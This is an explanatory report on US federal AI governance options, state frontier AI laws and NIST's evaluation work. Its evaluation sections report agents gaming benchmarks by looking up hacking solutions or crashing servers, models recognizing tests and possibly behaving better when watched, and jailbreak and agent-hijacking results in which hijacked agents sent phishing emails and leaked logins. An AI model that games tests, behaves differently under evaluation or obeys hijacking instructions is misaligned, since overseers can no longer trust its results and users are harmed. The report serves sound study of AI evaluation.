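# Institutional options for US federal AI governance: a standards body, a new agency, multinational law or a moratorium

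## What are the options, and what is already in place?

The United States governs artificial intelligence (AI) through voluntary federal programs, general laws that also cover AI companies, and a few recent state statutes. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. The debate about what the federal government should do centers on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI develop. A single model can write software, tutor a student or search a computer network for weaknesses, so it is not clearly the responsibility of any of the agencies that oversee medicines, aircraft or banks.

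Four proposals have circulated since the spring of 2023. The government could expand the measurement and standards work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency in the Department of Commerce. It could create a new regulator, join other countries in binding rules, or temporarily halt AI development. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, discussed all four in an April 2023 blog post and argued for starting with NIST.

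### The 2023 proposal

In *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023), Anthropic granted that proposals for new federal agencies, multinational legislation and a pause each had merit. It recommended more money for NIST, a simpler step that it called "shovel ready". NIST already ran a public test of face recognition software and had just published a voluntary guide to managing AI risks.

The request was small. In an accompanying memo, *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023), Anthropic asked Congress for $15 million and 22 staff positions above the level of fiscal 2023, the budget year that ended that September. NIST had already requested $5 million and about 11 of those positions, so Anthropic was adding roughly $10 million and 11 positions. Anthropic estimated that the 22 positions would double NIST's AI staff, which had stayed the same size since the start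 of 2022. The estimate is approximate because NIST's budget documents sometimes include AI in other programs. The new staff would have designed evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves) and checked whether existing ones were scientifically sound. They could also have run a voluntary testbed where developers looked for risks before release.

Anthropic argued for doing this early partly because a regulator that sets a safety threshold needs a way to tell which side of it a model falls on. In 2023 the field had no agreed method for doing so with systems whose abilities even their developers could not fully predict. Anthropic therefore called measurement "both an enabler and a prerequisite to effective regulation." The argument holds for laws that set a threshold, but it is less convincing for laws that make companies publish safety plans or report accidents. Legislatures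 can write those without an agreed test, and three states have since done so.

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because a regulator, a treaty or a pause could each have restricted its business, while more funding for NIST would have given the agency no power over it. Its cofounder Jack Clark conceded to VentureBeat that such a proposal from an AI company was "a little weird." He argued that without public money the companies would do all the measuring themselves, because only they were spending on it. Anthropic described NIST's work as a complement to independent audits and legislation, and said that measurement would not eliminate every risk.

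### The four options

Building up NIST would give more money, staff and computing power to work that the agency already does, and developers could still decline to cooperate without breaking the law. Much of its AI testing falls to a small center that began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025 and took its present name in autumn 2026. The center's web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and help for industry in writing voluntary standards. Although "superintelligence" ordinarily means a hypothetical AI that exceeds human ability across most domains, the Trump administration now uses "SI" for AI in general, as MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force* explains.

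A new regulator could compel companies to submit reports, admit auditors or hold back a model, depending on the powers Congress gave it. Proposals differ in scale. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would put an under secretary for AI security inside the Commerce Department to license private auditors, known as independent verification organizations, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. More ambitious proposals call for a separate agency.

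Multinational legislation means binding AI rules that cover several countries. Governments can negotiate a treaty, which the United States ratifies only if two-thirds of the senators present consent, or a body such as the European Union can legislate for all its members. The United States has no vote in the EU, but American companies that sell there have to follow its rules, so this option does not depend wholly on the US government. Shared rules prevent a developer from escaping them by moving to another participating country, and no participating country gains an edge by being lax. Current federal policy leans against this option. NIST lists among CAISI's tasks guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments."

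A moratorium here means a temporary legal halt to developing some class of AI systems. The law would have to define the class, how long the halt lasts and what ends it. Researchers proposed a pause in a 2023 open letter, but companies were free to ignore it. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further by announcing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would combine a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence.

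### Instruments, agencies and money

These proposals rely on legal instruments of very different force. A test of whether a model can break into a computer network unaided illustrates the differences. A standard is an agreed document that describes how to run the test and report the result. Developers may disregard it unless a law, rule or contract requires them to follow it. A rule is binding, and might require every developer above a certain size to run the test before release or be fined. Under a license, the company may not release the model until an agency has reviewed the result and given permission. An order requires a particular company to do something, such as withdraw a model this week. The FRONTIER Act combines these instruments. Its licenses would go to auditors rather than AI developers, and the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict development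 in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk."

In rulemaking, an agency publishes a draft rule, invites public comment, responds to the significant objections and issues a final text, which companies can then challenge in court. This process commonly takes more than a year. An agency can make rules only within powers that Congress has granted by statute.

Where Congress places those powers affects who controls them. An office in a department, such as NIST, answers to a cabinet secretary, who answers to the president. It can use the department's lawyers, buildings and hiring system, but it competes with the department's other work for attention. An independent commission, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has several members who serve fixed terms and decide by vote. Congress limited the president's power to dismiss members in order to give these commissions some independence from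 the White House, though the Supreme Court has narrowed that protection since 2020. A cabinet department is much larger, with a range of offices under a secretary. Congress last created a department in 2002, for homeland security.

Congress funds a program in two steps. An authorization is a law that permits the program and usually caps its spending. An appropriation is a separate law, normally passed each year, that provides the money, often less than the authorization allows. This explains much of what Anthropic meant by "shovel ready." NIST was already working on AI measurement, so Anthropic could address its request to the House and Senate subcommittees that write the Commerce Department's appropriation. A new regulator would need a statute to create it and define its powers, then an appropriation, then staff, before it could begin rulemaking.

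Lawmakers also have to decide which developers a law covers. Most recent texts use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform in building a model from data. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations, which ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second would reach in about 116 days. The statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) counts the original training run and any later training that the developer adds. The threshold is practical because a company can estimate its compute before training starts. But compute measures only what goes into a model, and an efficient developer could build a dangerous model with less. California's legislators acknowledged in the same statute that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future, and they told the state's technology department to review the definitions every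 year from 2027.

### The other moratorium

In US debate, "moratorium" often means a freeze on state AI laws rather than on AI development. Such a freeze is a form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Preemption can set a ceiling, which bars states from going beyond the federal rule, or a floor, which displaces weaker state laws but allows stricter ones.

A ten-year freeze on state AI laws nearly reached a final vote in 2025 as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on July 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). President Trump then tried other ways to block state laws, beginning with a December 2025 executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge them in court. None of these efforts had become a statute by late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group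 EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Congress is still debating a shorter version. A bipartisan House proposal in June 2026 would have preempted state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Democrat Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two lead sponsors, has since been rewriting the bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on to the changes by December 1 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse, and a sponsor would have to reintroduce it.

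### The law in December 2026

No federal statute currently requires a developer to test a frontier model before releasing it. CAISI works by agreement with companies, and the review of new models that President Trump established by executive order in June 2026 is also voluntary. Ordinary law still applies, and the Justice Department launched a task force in November to coordinate criminal and civil cases that involve AI. But the duties specific to frontier developers come from the states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, argued at a Washington panel that states stepped in because Congress had not acted (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

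California, New York and Illinois have enacted similar frontier AI laws. Each applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. All three focus on "catastrophic risk," meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, or a model escaping its developer's control. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce such risks, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The differences described below are drawn from the law firm Latham & Watkins's comparison, *Illinois Joins Growing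 State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration or disclosure filing | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
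| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York has also created a small regulator, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. It is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, so its federal equivalent would be an office within a department. The office has rulemaking authority, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

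None of the three laws sets a level of danger at which a model fails. Each developer defines its own thresholds and describes how it tests against them. Even the Illinois audit, as described in the bill text published as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, checks whether the company has complied with its legal duties, which include following its own framework. An auditor could find full compliance at a company with poorly chosen thresholds. Anthropic identified this gap in its 2023 argument about measurement, and the states have passed laws without closing it.

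State laws also leave room for federal standards. Large developers' frameworks must explain how they incorporate national and international standards, which gives NIST's voluntary documents some legal relevance. For incident reports, the text of California's law that AGORA reproduces goes further. It lets the state designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent to its own reporting requirements, and a developer may then choose to follow that document instead. Failing to meet it counts as a violation of California law, so a federal guideline that isn't binding under federal law could become enforceable in California. Illinois has a similar provision, but the federal document would also have to require independent audits.

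## How does NIST's measurement work, and does it carry over to advanced AI?

NIST's statute centers on measurement, and the agency cannot fine a company or order a product off the market. Congress founded it in 1901, as the National Bureau of Standards, to give American industry common units and reliable instruments. NIST maintains the national references for quantities such as mass and voltage, develops test methods, and helps companies and other agencies use them. The National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021, extended this work to AI and directed NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. States have begun to give NIST's documents legal weight, so it matters whether its methods suit AI.

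### How NIST measures a property

NIST starts by defining a quantity precisely enough that two laboratories would measure the same thing. It also needs reference data or materials for which it already knows the right answer. For instance, it sells peanut butter of certified composition, which food laboratories use to check their instruments. A written test method fixes the conditions that could change the result. NIST or outside laboratories run the method on several products and report each result with a range of uncertainty. Without that range, a buyer cannot tell whether a difference between two products is real or due to chance.

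NIST's face recognition test, which Anthropic held up as a model in 2023, applies the same steps to software. The software turns each photo into a list of numbers, calculates how similar two lists are, and declares a match when the score reaches a threshold. Its accuracy depends on how often it makes two kinds of error: false positives, which match two different people, and false negatives, which fail to match two photos of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so a vendor can advertise a very low rate of either error by choosing the threshold. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, therefore reported both rates at a fixed threshold, which is how most real systems operate.

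NIST's study measured whether the errors fall more heavily on some groups of people. It used four federal photo collections: mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Together they held 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, with records of sex, age and either race or country of birth. Ninety-nine developers had submitted 189 mostly commercial algorithms, and NIST ran each one as submitted, without retraining it.

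False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. With a hundredfold difference, an algorithm that wrongly matches one in 100,000 pairs of strangers from one country wrongly matches one in 1,000 from another. In the immigration photos, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from Chinese developers, however, had low rates for East Asian faces. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men. False negative rates varied much less, usually by a factor of less than three.

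Some of the algorithms that search a whole database, rather than compare two photos, had no detectable difference in false positives. Grother and colleagues declined to average results across algorithms, which they likened to averaging the temperatures in Montreal and Miami. Instead, they published more than 1,200 pages of charts on individual products. They did not investigate causes. They also used no images from the internet or video surveillance, so the results do not cover a police search of security camera footage.

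The Security Industry Association, a trade group with an interest in sales, drew a reassuring conclusion from NIST's data. Its *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* (2020) says that the best-known federal uses already relied on some of the top performers. Customs and Border Protection, for example, used software from NEC, whose algorithm NIST had ranked as the most accurate on many measures. The association also pointed out that only four of 116 algorithms tested on mugshots had a false match rate above 1 percent for any group. That is compatible with NIST's finding, since a rate can be low for every group and still be a hundred times higher for one than another.

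The effect on developers is harder to establish. NIST had sent them demographic results since 2017, but Grother and colleagues could say only that this may have led to improvements in some cases, because the developers' main incentive in the test was to reduce false negatives overall. NIST planned to change that incentive by reporting results to reward equal false positive rates. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page lists a follow-up report from 2022 and a table of differences by age, sex and race, last updated in March 2025.

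Enforcement came from the FTC, which in December 2024 accused a company called IntelliVision of falsely advertising its face recognition software as free of racial and gender bias. Its complaint relied partly on NIST's tests, in which the software's error rates varied with sex and region of birth. NIST had run the tests without knowing that anyone would use the results in a case, and the FTC did not have to build its own laboratory.

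### How voluntary work becomes binding

Encryption is the most developed example. A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that encrypts a device's data. NIST writes the security standard for modules, known as FIPS 140-3, and accredits private laboratories to test products against it. NIST and its Canadian partner agency then review the laboratory's report and issue a certificate. Under federal law, agencies may use only certified modules to protect sensitive unclassified data. Vendors that never sell to the government can ignore the standard, but many vendors comply because the government is such a large customer.

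Vendors have often waited more than a year for a certificate. Because each certificate covers a particular version of a product, a vendor that patches a security hole may need a new certificate. AI developers replace or update their models every few months, so a similar scheme for frontier models would run into this problem almost at once.

For voting machines, Congress split the work between NIST and the Election Assistance Commission, which the Help America Vote Act of 2002 created after the disputed presidential election of 2000. NIST's director chairs the committee that drafts guidelines for voting systems, and NIST evaluates the laboratories that will test them. The commission votes on the guidelines, accredits the laboratories and certifies the machines, and each state decides whether to require the federal certificate. This split spares NIST from ruling on individual machines, but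 it also means that technical work can go unused when the deciding body cannot act. The commission had too few members to vote from late 2010 until the start of 2015, so it could not adopt revised guidelines.

Contracts can make a standard binding without a new regulator. Defense contractors that handle sensitive information must meet NIST security requirements because their contracts incorporate them, and a contractor that falsely claims to comply risks a fraud suit. Statutes can also make following a standard part of a legal defense. A Texas law in force since January 2026 protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognized framework.

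The Texas provision refers to a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023. The framework sorts an organization's work into four functions: "govern" (assigning responsibility for AI risks), "map" (recording what a system is for and whom it could harm), "measure" (choosing and running tests), and "manage" (deciding what to do about the results). It sets no acceptable level of risk, requires no particular test, and involves no certificate or filing with NIST. Two companies could follow it conscientiously and reach opposite decisions about releasing the same model.

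When a law cites the most recent version of a NIST document, as the Texas law does, NIST's later revisions apply too. In a March 2026 update on its AI work, NIST (2026) listed among its tasks revising the framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Each administration can therefore revise the framework, and in Texas a change to the companion guidance can alter a company's legal position without a legislative vote.

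### What the tests can measure in a frontier model

Face recognition suits NIST's method unusually well because the software does one thing, and every pair of photos either shows the same person or doesn't. The properties of frontier models that worry legislators, such as the ability to help a novice make a chemical weapon, are much harder to define, and nobody can test them directly.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) distinguishes several ways a test can fail to support a conclusion. A test has construct validity if it measures what the tester intends to measure, and ecological validity if its setting resembles real use. Inference validity concerns which claims a tester can properly draw from the result. DualChem, a new chemistry benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks), shows why these distinctions matter. Scale AI, a company that sells AI testing, developed it with CAISSI.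 Experts chose 600 questions about chemistry with both legitimate and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that roughly 30 frontier models answered about half of them correctly, and the best reached about 67 percent.

A score of 67 percent is evidence about what a model knows, but it does not establish that an untrained person could carry out a dangerous synthesis with the model's help. To test that, researchers need to compare people who have the model with people who have only an internet search. This comparison costs far more and takes longer than testing the model alone.

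#### Results depend on the tester's effort

A frontier model can score badly because it lacks an ability or because the testers did not draw that ability out. Testers call this work elicitation. It includes rewording the instructions, providing tools and allowing the model more computation, which they measure in tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, found that changing the token budget alone can greatly change a test result. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a model's hacking ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80 percent of the time. For the best models, the estimated horizon was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. No model finished a simulated network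 attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens.

The same effect distorts estimates of progress. Newer models make better use of a large budget, so the trend over the past year was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, with budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. They let models resubmit answers, and in half the trials told them whether each answer was right. Larger budgets helped a great deal in advanced mathematics, but on a set of medical conversations every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

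A statute might require a license for any model with a hacking horizon above eight hours. On AISI's estimates, the same model would fall well below that threshold at the smaller budget and well above it at the larger one, even if both tests were run honestly. Congress or an agency would have to specify the budget as well as the threshold, and revise the budget as computing gets cheaper.

Elicitation can also inflate a score. If testers keep adjusting their instructions on the same questions they use for their reported results, they fit the instructions to those questions. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls this one of the most common and most consequential mistakes. The network, whose members include the United States, nine other governments or blocs, and their testing bodies, advises evaluators to tune on one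 set of questions and report results only from a second set they have not looked at.

#### Models may recognize a test

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to tell which of 746 transcripts came from evaluations and which came from ordinary use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Within each company's family, the newest model scored highest.

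That experiment measured whether models can recognize a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or behave differently as a result. Studies conflict on whether behavior changes, as *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) explains. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that when openly available reasoning models remarked that they were being tested, their benchmark behavior changed little. Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being tested reduced covert misbehavior. If that holds widely, a clean test result could partly reflect models behaving better because they think they are being tested.

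At least one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (how well the model's conduct matches what its developer intends) because the model appeared to recognize the tests, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

Car regulators have faced a similar problem. Volkswagen programmed diesel engines to detect laboratory emissions tests and pollute less during them, and researchers uncovered the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. The comparison is imperfect because Volkswagen's engineers programmed this behavior deliberately, while an AI model could behave differently in tests without its developer intending it. But the remedy partly carries over, since testers could compare a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in real use if developers gave them access to the records.

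#### Benchmarks wear out

A benchmark can lose its value through saturation or contamination. Saturation occurs when the leading models all score near the maximum, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish them. Contamination occurs when the questions, or close copies, get into a model's training data, so a high score may reflect memorization. NIST avoided contamination in face recognition by keeping its photos private, and Scale has withheld the DualChem questions for the same reason.

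NIST now wants to do this for AI generally. In July 2026 its testing division launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), the closest thing so far to the testbed that Anthropic had requested. Outside organizations contribute private datasets, developers volunteer their models, and NIST publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. In its road map, NIST (2026) envisages hundreds of tests after four phases of growth, but it gives no dates and makes the pace depend on capacity and participation. AITE opened with three tests and results for one model. The tests cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in video, not the catastrophic risks in the state laws. In its *FAQs*, NIST cautions users not to expect similar performance on new data or tasks.

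Private questions solve only part of the problem. Outsiders cannot check a hidden test for mistakes, so they have to trust the organization that runs it. Models can still saturate the test, so somebody has to keep paying experts to write harder questions.

#### Agents are harder to test than answers

An agent is a model that uses tools and takes a series of actions, such as searching a network and running programs, instead of giving a single answer. This gives it more ways to pass a test without demonstrating the ability being tested. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched the records of tests that NIST's AI center had run and found false successes that an automatic grader had counted as passes. Some agents looked up the solutions to hacking exercises online, and others crashed a server when the task was to exploit a particular flaw in it. These false successes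 occurred in less than 5 percent of runs on every benchmark they reported, though they described their figures as lower bounds.

Agents also behave inconsistently. Researchers at Princeton tested 14 frontier models in more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times, and often got different outcomes under identical conditions. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability improved only marginally. The researchers distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks, which an operator can identify and avoid, from one that fails unpredictably, though both could have the same average score. An average also ignores the severity of failures, counting a badly formatted reply the same as a deleted database.

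### What 300 clean runs prove

Imagine that testers watch for one specific failure, say an agent leaving its test environment, and run the agent 300 times without seeing it. Let p be the chance of failure on any run. If the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^300. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5 percent:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

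The testers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. If people then used the agent a million times a day, a failure rate just under 1 percent, which the test does not rule out, would mean almost 10,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the testers would need about 3 million runs without a failure.

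The 1 percent bound depends on several assumptions. If the 300 runs consist of 30 tasks repeated ten times each, and the outcome depends entirely on the task, the testers have only 30 observations and the bound rises to 9.5 percent. If their grader misses half of all failures, the bound doubles to about 2 percent. Most importantly, the bound applies only to conditions like those in the test, so it does not cover a criminal who tries thousands of prompts to find one that works, or a model that recognizes the test and would act differently elsewhere.

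NIST has addressed part of this in a statistical guide, AI 800-3. NIST's February 2026 *New Report* announcement distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. People usually want the second figure, which has a wider range of uncertainty because the benchmark is only a sample. Two models can differ clearly on the benchmark without good evidence that they would differ on similar questions.

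NIST applied its methods to 22 models on three common benchmarks. A group of models averaged about 83 percent on each of two sets of logic and word problems. But their answers to the same question were fairly consistent across attempts on one set and varied more on the other. The average doesn't show this difference between predictable and unpredictable failure, which the Princeton researchers also found in agents. The guide can help show such differences, but no statistical method can correct for a test that measures the wrong thing.

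### Are standards premature?

One argument against early standards is that they could lock in poor testing methods. In January 2026, NIST issued draft AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, acknowledges that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge." International standards commonly take about three years to write, and a wrong choice can persist for longer. If a standard had set the token budget for hacking tests at 2.5 million, as AISI did in earlier research, laboratories across the world would now be understating what the best models can do.

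The opposing argument is that regulation without measurement is arbitrary, a stronger form of the case Anthropic made for measurement in 2023. This is also a legal problem, because under the Administrative Procedure Act a court can strike down a rule as arbitrary if the agency cannot explain how the evidence led to it. An agency that banned every model scoring above 60 on some benchmark would have to show why it chose 60 and why the score predicts harm.

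Courts can uphold a rule despite scientific uncertainty. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court held that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. Weak measurement makes a rule harder to defend, but an agency that acknowledges the uncertainty and explains its caution may still win.

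The case for waiting is much stronger for standards that set a pass mark than for standards on how to run and report a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science already advises evaluators to record the model version and settings, state whether safeguards were on, keep full logs, report the uncertainty, and disclose any sign that the model recognized the test. A standard could require all of this today and remain useful when the benchmarks change. Reports in a common format would also let a future regulator compare results across laboratories before choosing a threshold.

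NIST seems to be moving in this direction. In March 2025 it announced a pilot called Zero Drafts, in which its staff write early versions of standards to speed up the work of the private bodies that normally produce them. AI testing is one of the first two topics. A separate draft from August 2026 sets out a four-stage method for organizations to design tests for their own needs, as ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes. However, two companies that design their own tests may produce results that nobody can compare.

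The agreed guidance is also least detailed on the most serious risks. The international document covers automated tests of ability, but does not cover in detail agents, attempts to defeat safeguards, a model's tendency to misbehave, or studies of how much a model helps a human user. Most of the catastrophes that the state laws describe fall under one of these topics. NIST's draft gives some guidance on agents, but a regulator that wanted to license frontier models in 2027 would have to develop much of its testing method itself or rely on the developers' methods.

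Even with better measurement, NIST would have no authority to decide how much risk is tolerable. After testing 189 face recognition algorithms, Grother and colleagues noted that nobody had ever formally specified how large a difference between demographic groups was tolerable in any biometric application. For frontier models, the tolerable risk is a decision for Congress, or for an agency to which it delegates the choice.

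## What has NIST's AI center achieved, and what has held it back?

NIST's AI center has persuaded five leading developers to let it test their models and has published detailed comparisons of American and Chinese AI. It has done this with a small budget and no power to compel anyone. In 2026 it lost two directors and much of its freedom to publish. Its record is the best evidence so far of what a federal measurement body can do about frontier models without legal authority.

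### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 to lead federal work on AI safety, including tests of advanced models. Congress has never passed a law establishing it, so a commerce secretary can change its name and mission by announcement. Howard Lutnick did so in June 2025, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the department's complaint that earlier officials had imposed "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security.

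The center kept testing models, but its focus narrowed to what NIST calls "demonstrable risks," such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses Chinese systems for hidden malicious behavior and tracks how widely people use them. Representative Jay Obernolte, who wants to write the center into law, told a House hearing that it had "many of the same functions" under both administrations, MeriTalk reported.

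The latest name change altered less. The center became CAISSI around September 30, 2026, when NIST's general AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017), already used the administration's preferred term. The center's mission page now refers to "SI systems" instead of AI, but the center is still industry's main point of contact in the government for testing.

### Voluntary agreements with developers

The center gets access to unreleased models through agreements with the companies that make them. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. They covered testing before and after public release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described them as memoranda of understanding that are not legally binding.

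Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with the center in May 2026. By then, the center had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had also completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

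Developers often give the center versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, because a model that refuses to write hacking software would otherwise score the same as one that cannot write it. Specialists from other agencies can take part through a task force called TRAINS, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings. Government testers can therefore use secret knowledge of weapons or foreign hacking methods that private auditors would not have.

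This access has led to some fixes. NIST (2025) reported that the center worked with Britain's AISI in 2025 to look for security flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and that both companies then described improvements they had made. OpenAI, which benefits from appearing cooperative, wrote that the work on agents was already helping its users.

But a company can release a model regardless of how it does on the center's tests. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the section of its website that described the newest agreements, without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Federal purchasing may give the test results more force. NIST announced that the center has an agreement to support evaluations of AI that the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, buys for a service called USAi.

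### What the published evaluations found

The center's most detailed public work compares Chinese models with American ones. In September 2025 it reported on three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes the 19 benchmarks used. Some were public, and the center built others with universities and federal agencies and kept them private.

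The best American model did better than the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, but the gap in security was wider. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt that tries to make a model ignore its safety rules, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The testers also tried to hijack agents with instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, some hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on the user's login details.

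Lutnick used the results to promote American products, declaring that "American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted." Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the evaluation a political hit piece. He develops open models without safety restrictions, so he has a stake in the argument. He objected that outsiders could not reproduce the private benchmarks, and that the center had counted how often models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives without testing American models for American bias. He also said it had blurred the difference between sending data to DeepSeek's servers in China and running a downloaded copy on one's own computer.

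Keeping test questions private is a reasonable way to guard against contamination. Hartford was wrong to say the center compared DeepSeek with no other open model, because one of the three OpenAI models, gpt-oss, was open. But one other open model is not enough to show whether poor resistance to jailbreaks is typical of open models or particular to DeepSeek. The complaint about bias is harder to answer, because counting one government's narratives doesn't show whether a model is unusually biased.

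#### Measuring an eight-month gap

In April 2026 the center tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and published much more of its method. V4 is an open-weight model, meaning that its developer publishes the numbers that make it up, so anyone can run or modify it. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put it about eight months behind the most advanced American models.

To combine results from different benchmarks, the center adapted item response theory, a statistical method for scoring exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. It estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers, using this formula:

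chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The center rescaled the ability scores so that every 200 points triple the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek's V4 scored 800, each with a margin of error of 28. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of tasks that V4 solves half the time. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of only two months.

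The difference between the two estimates comes largely from the choice of tests:

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 79% | 74% |
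| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

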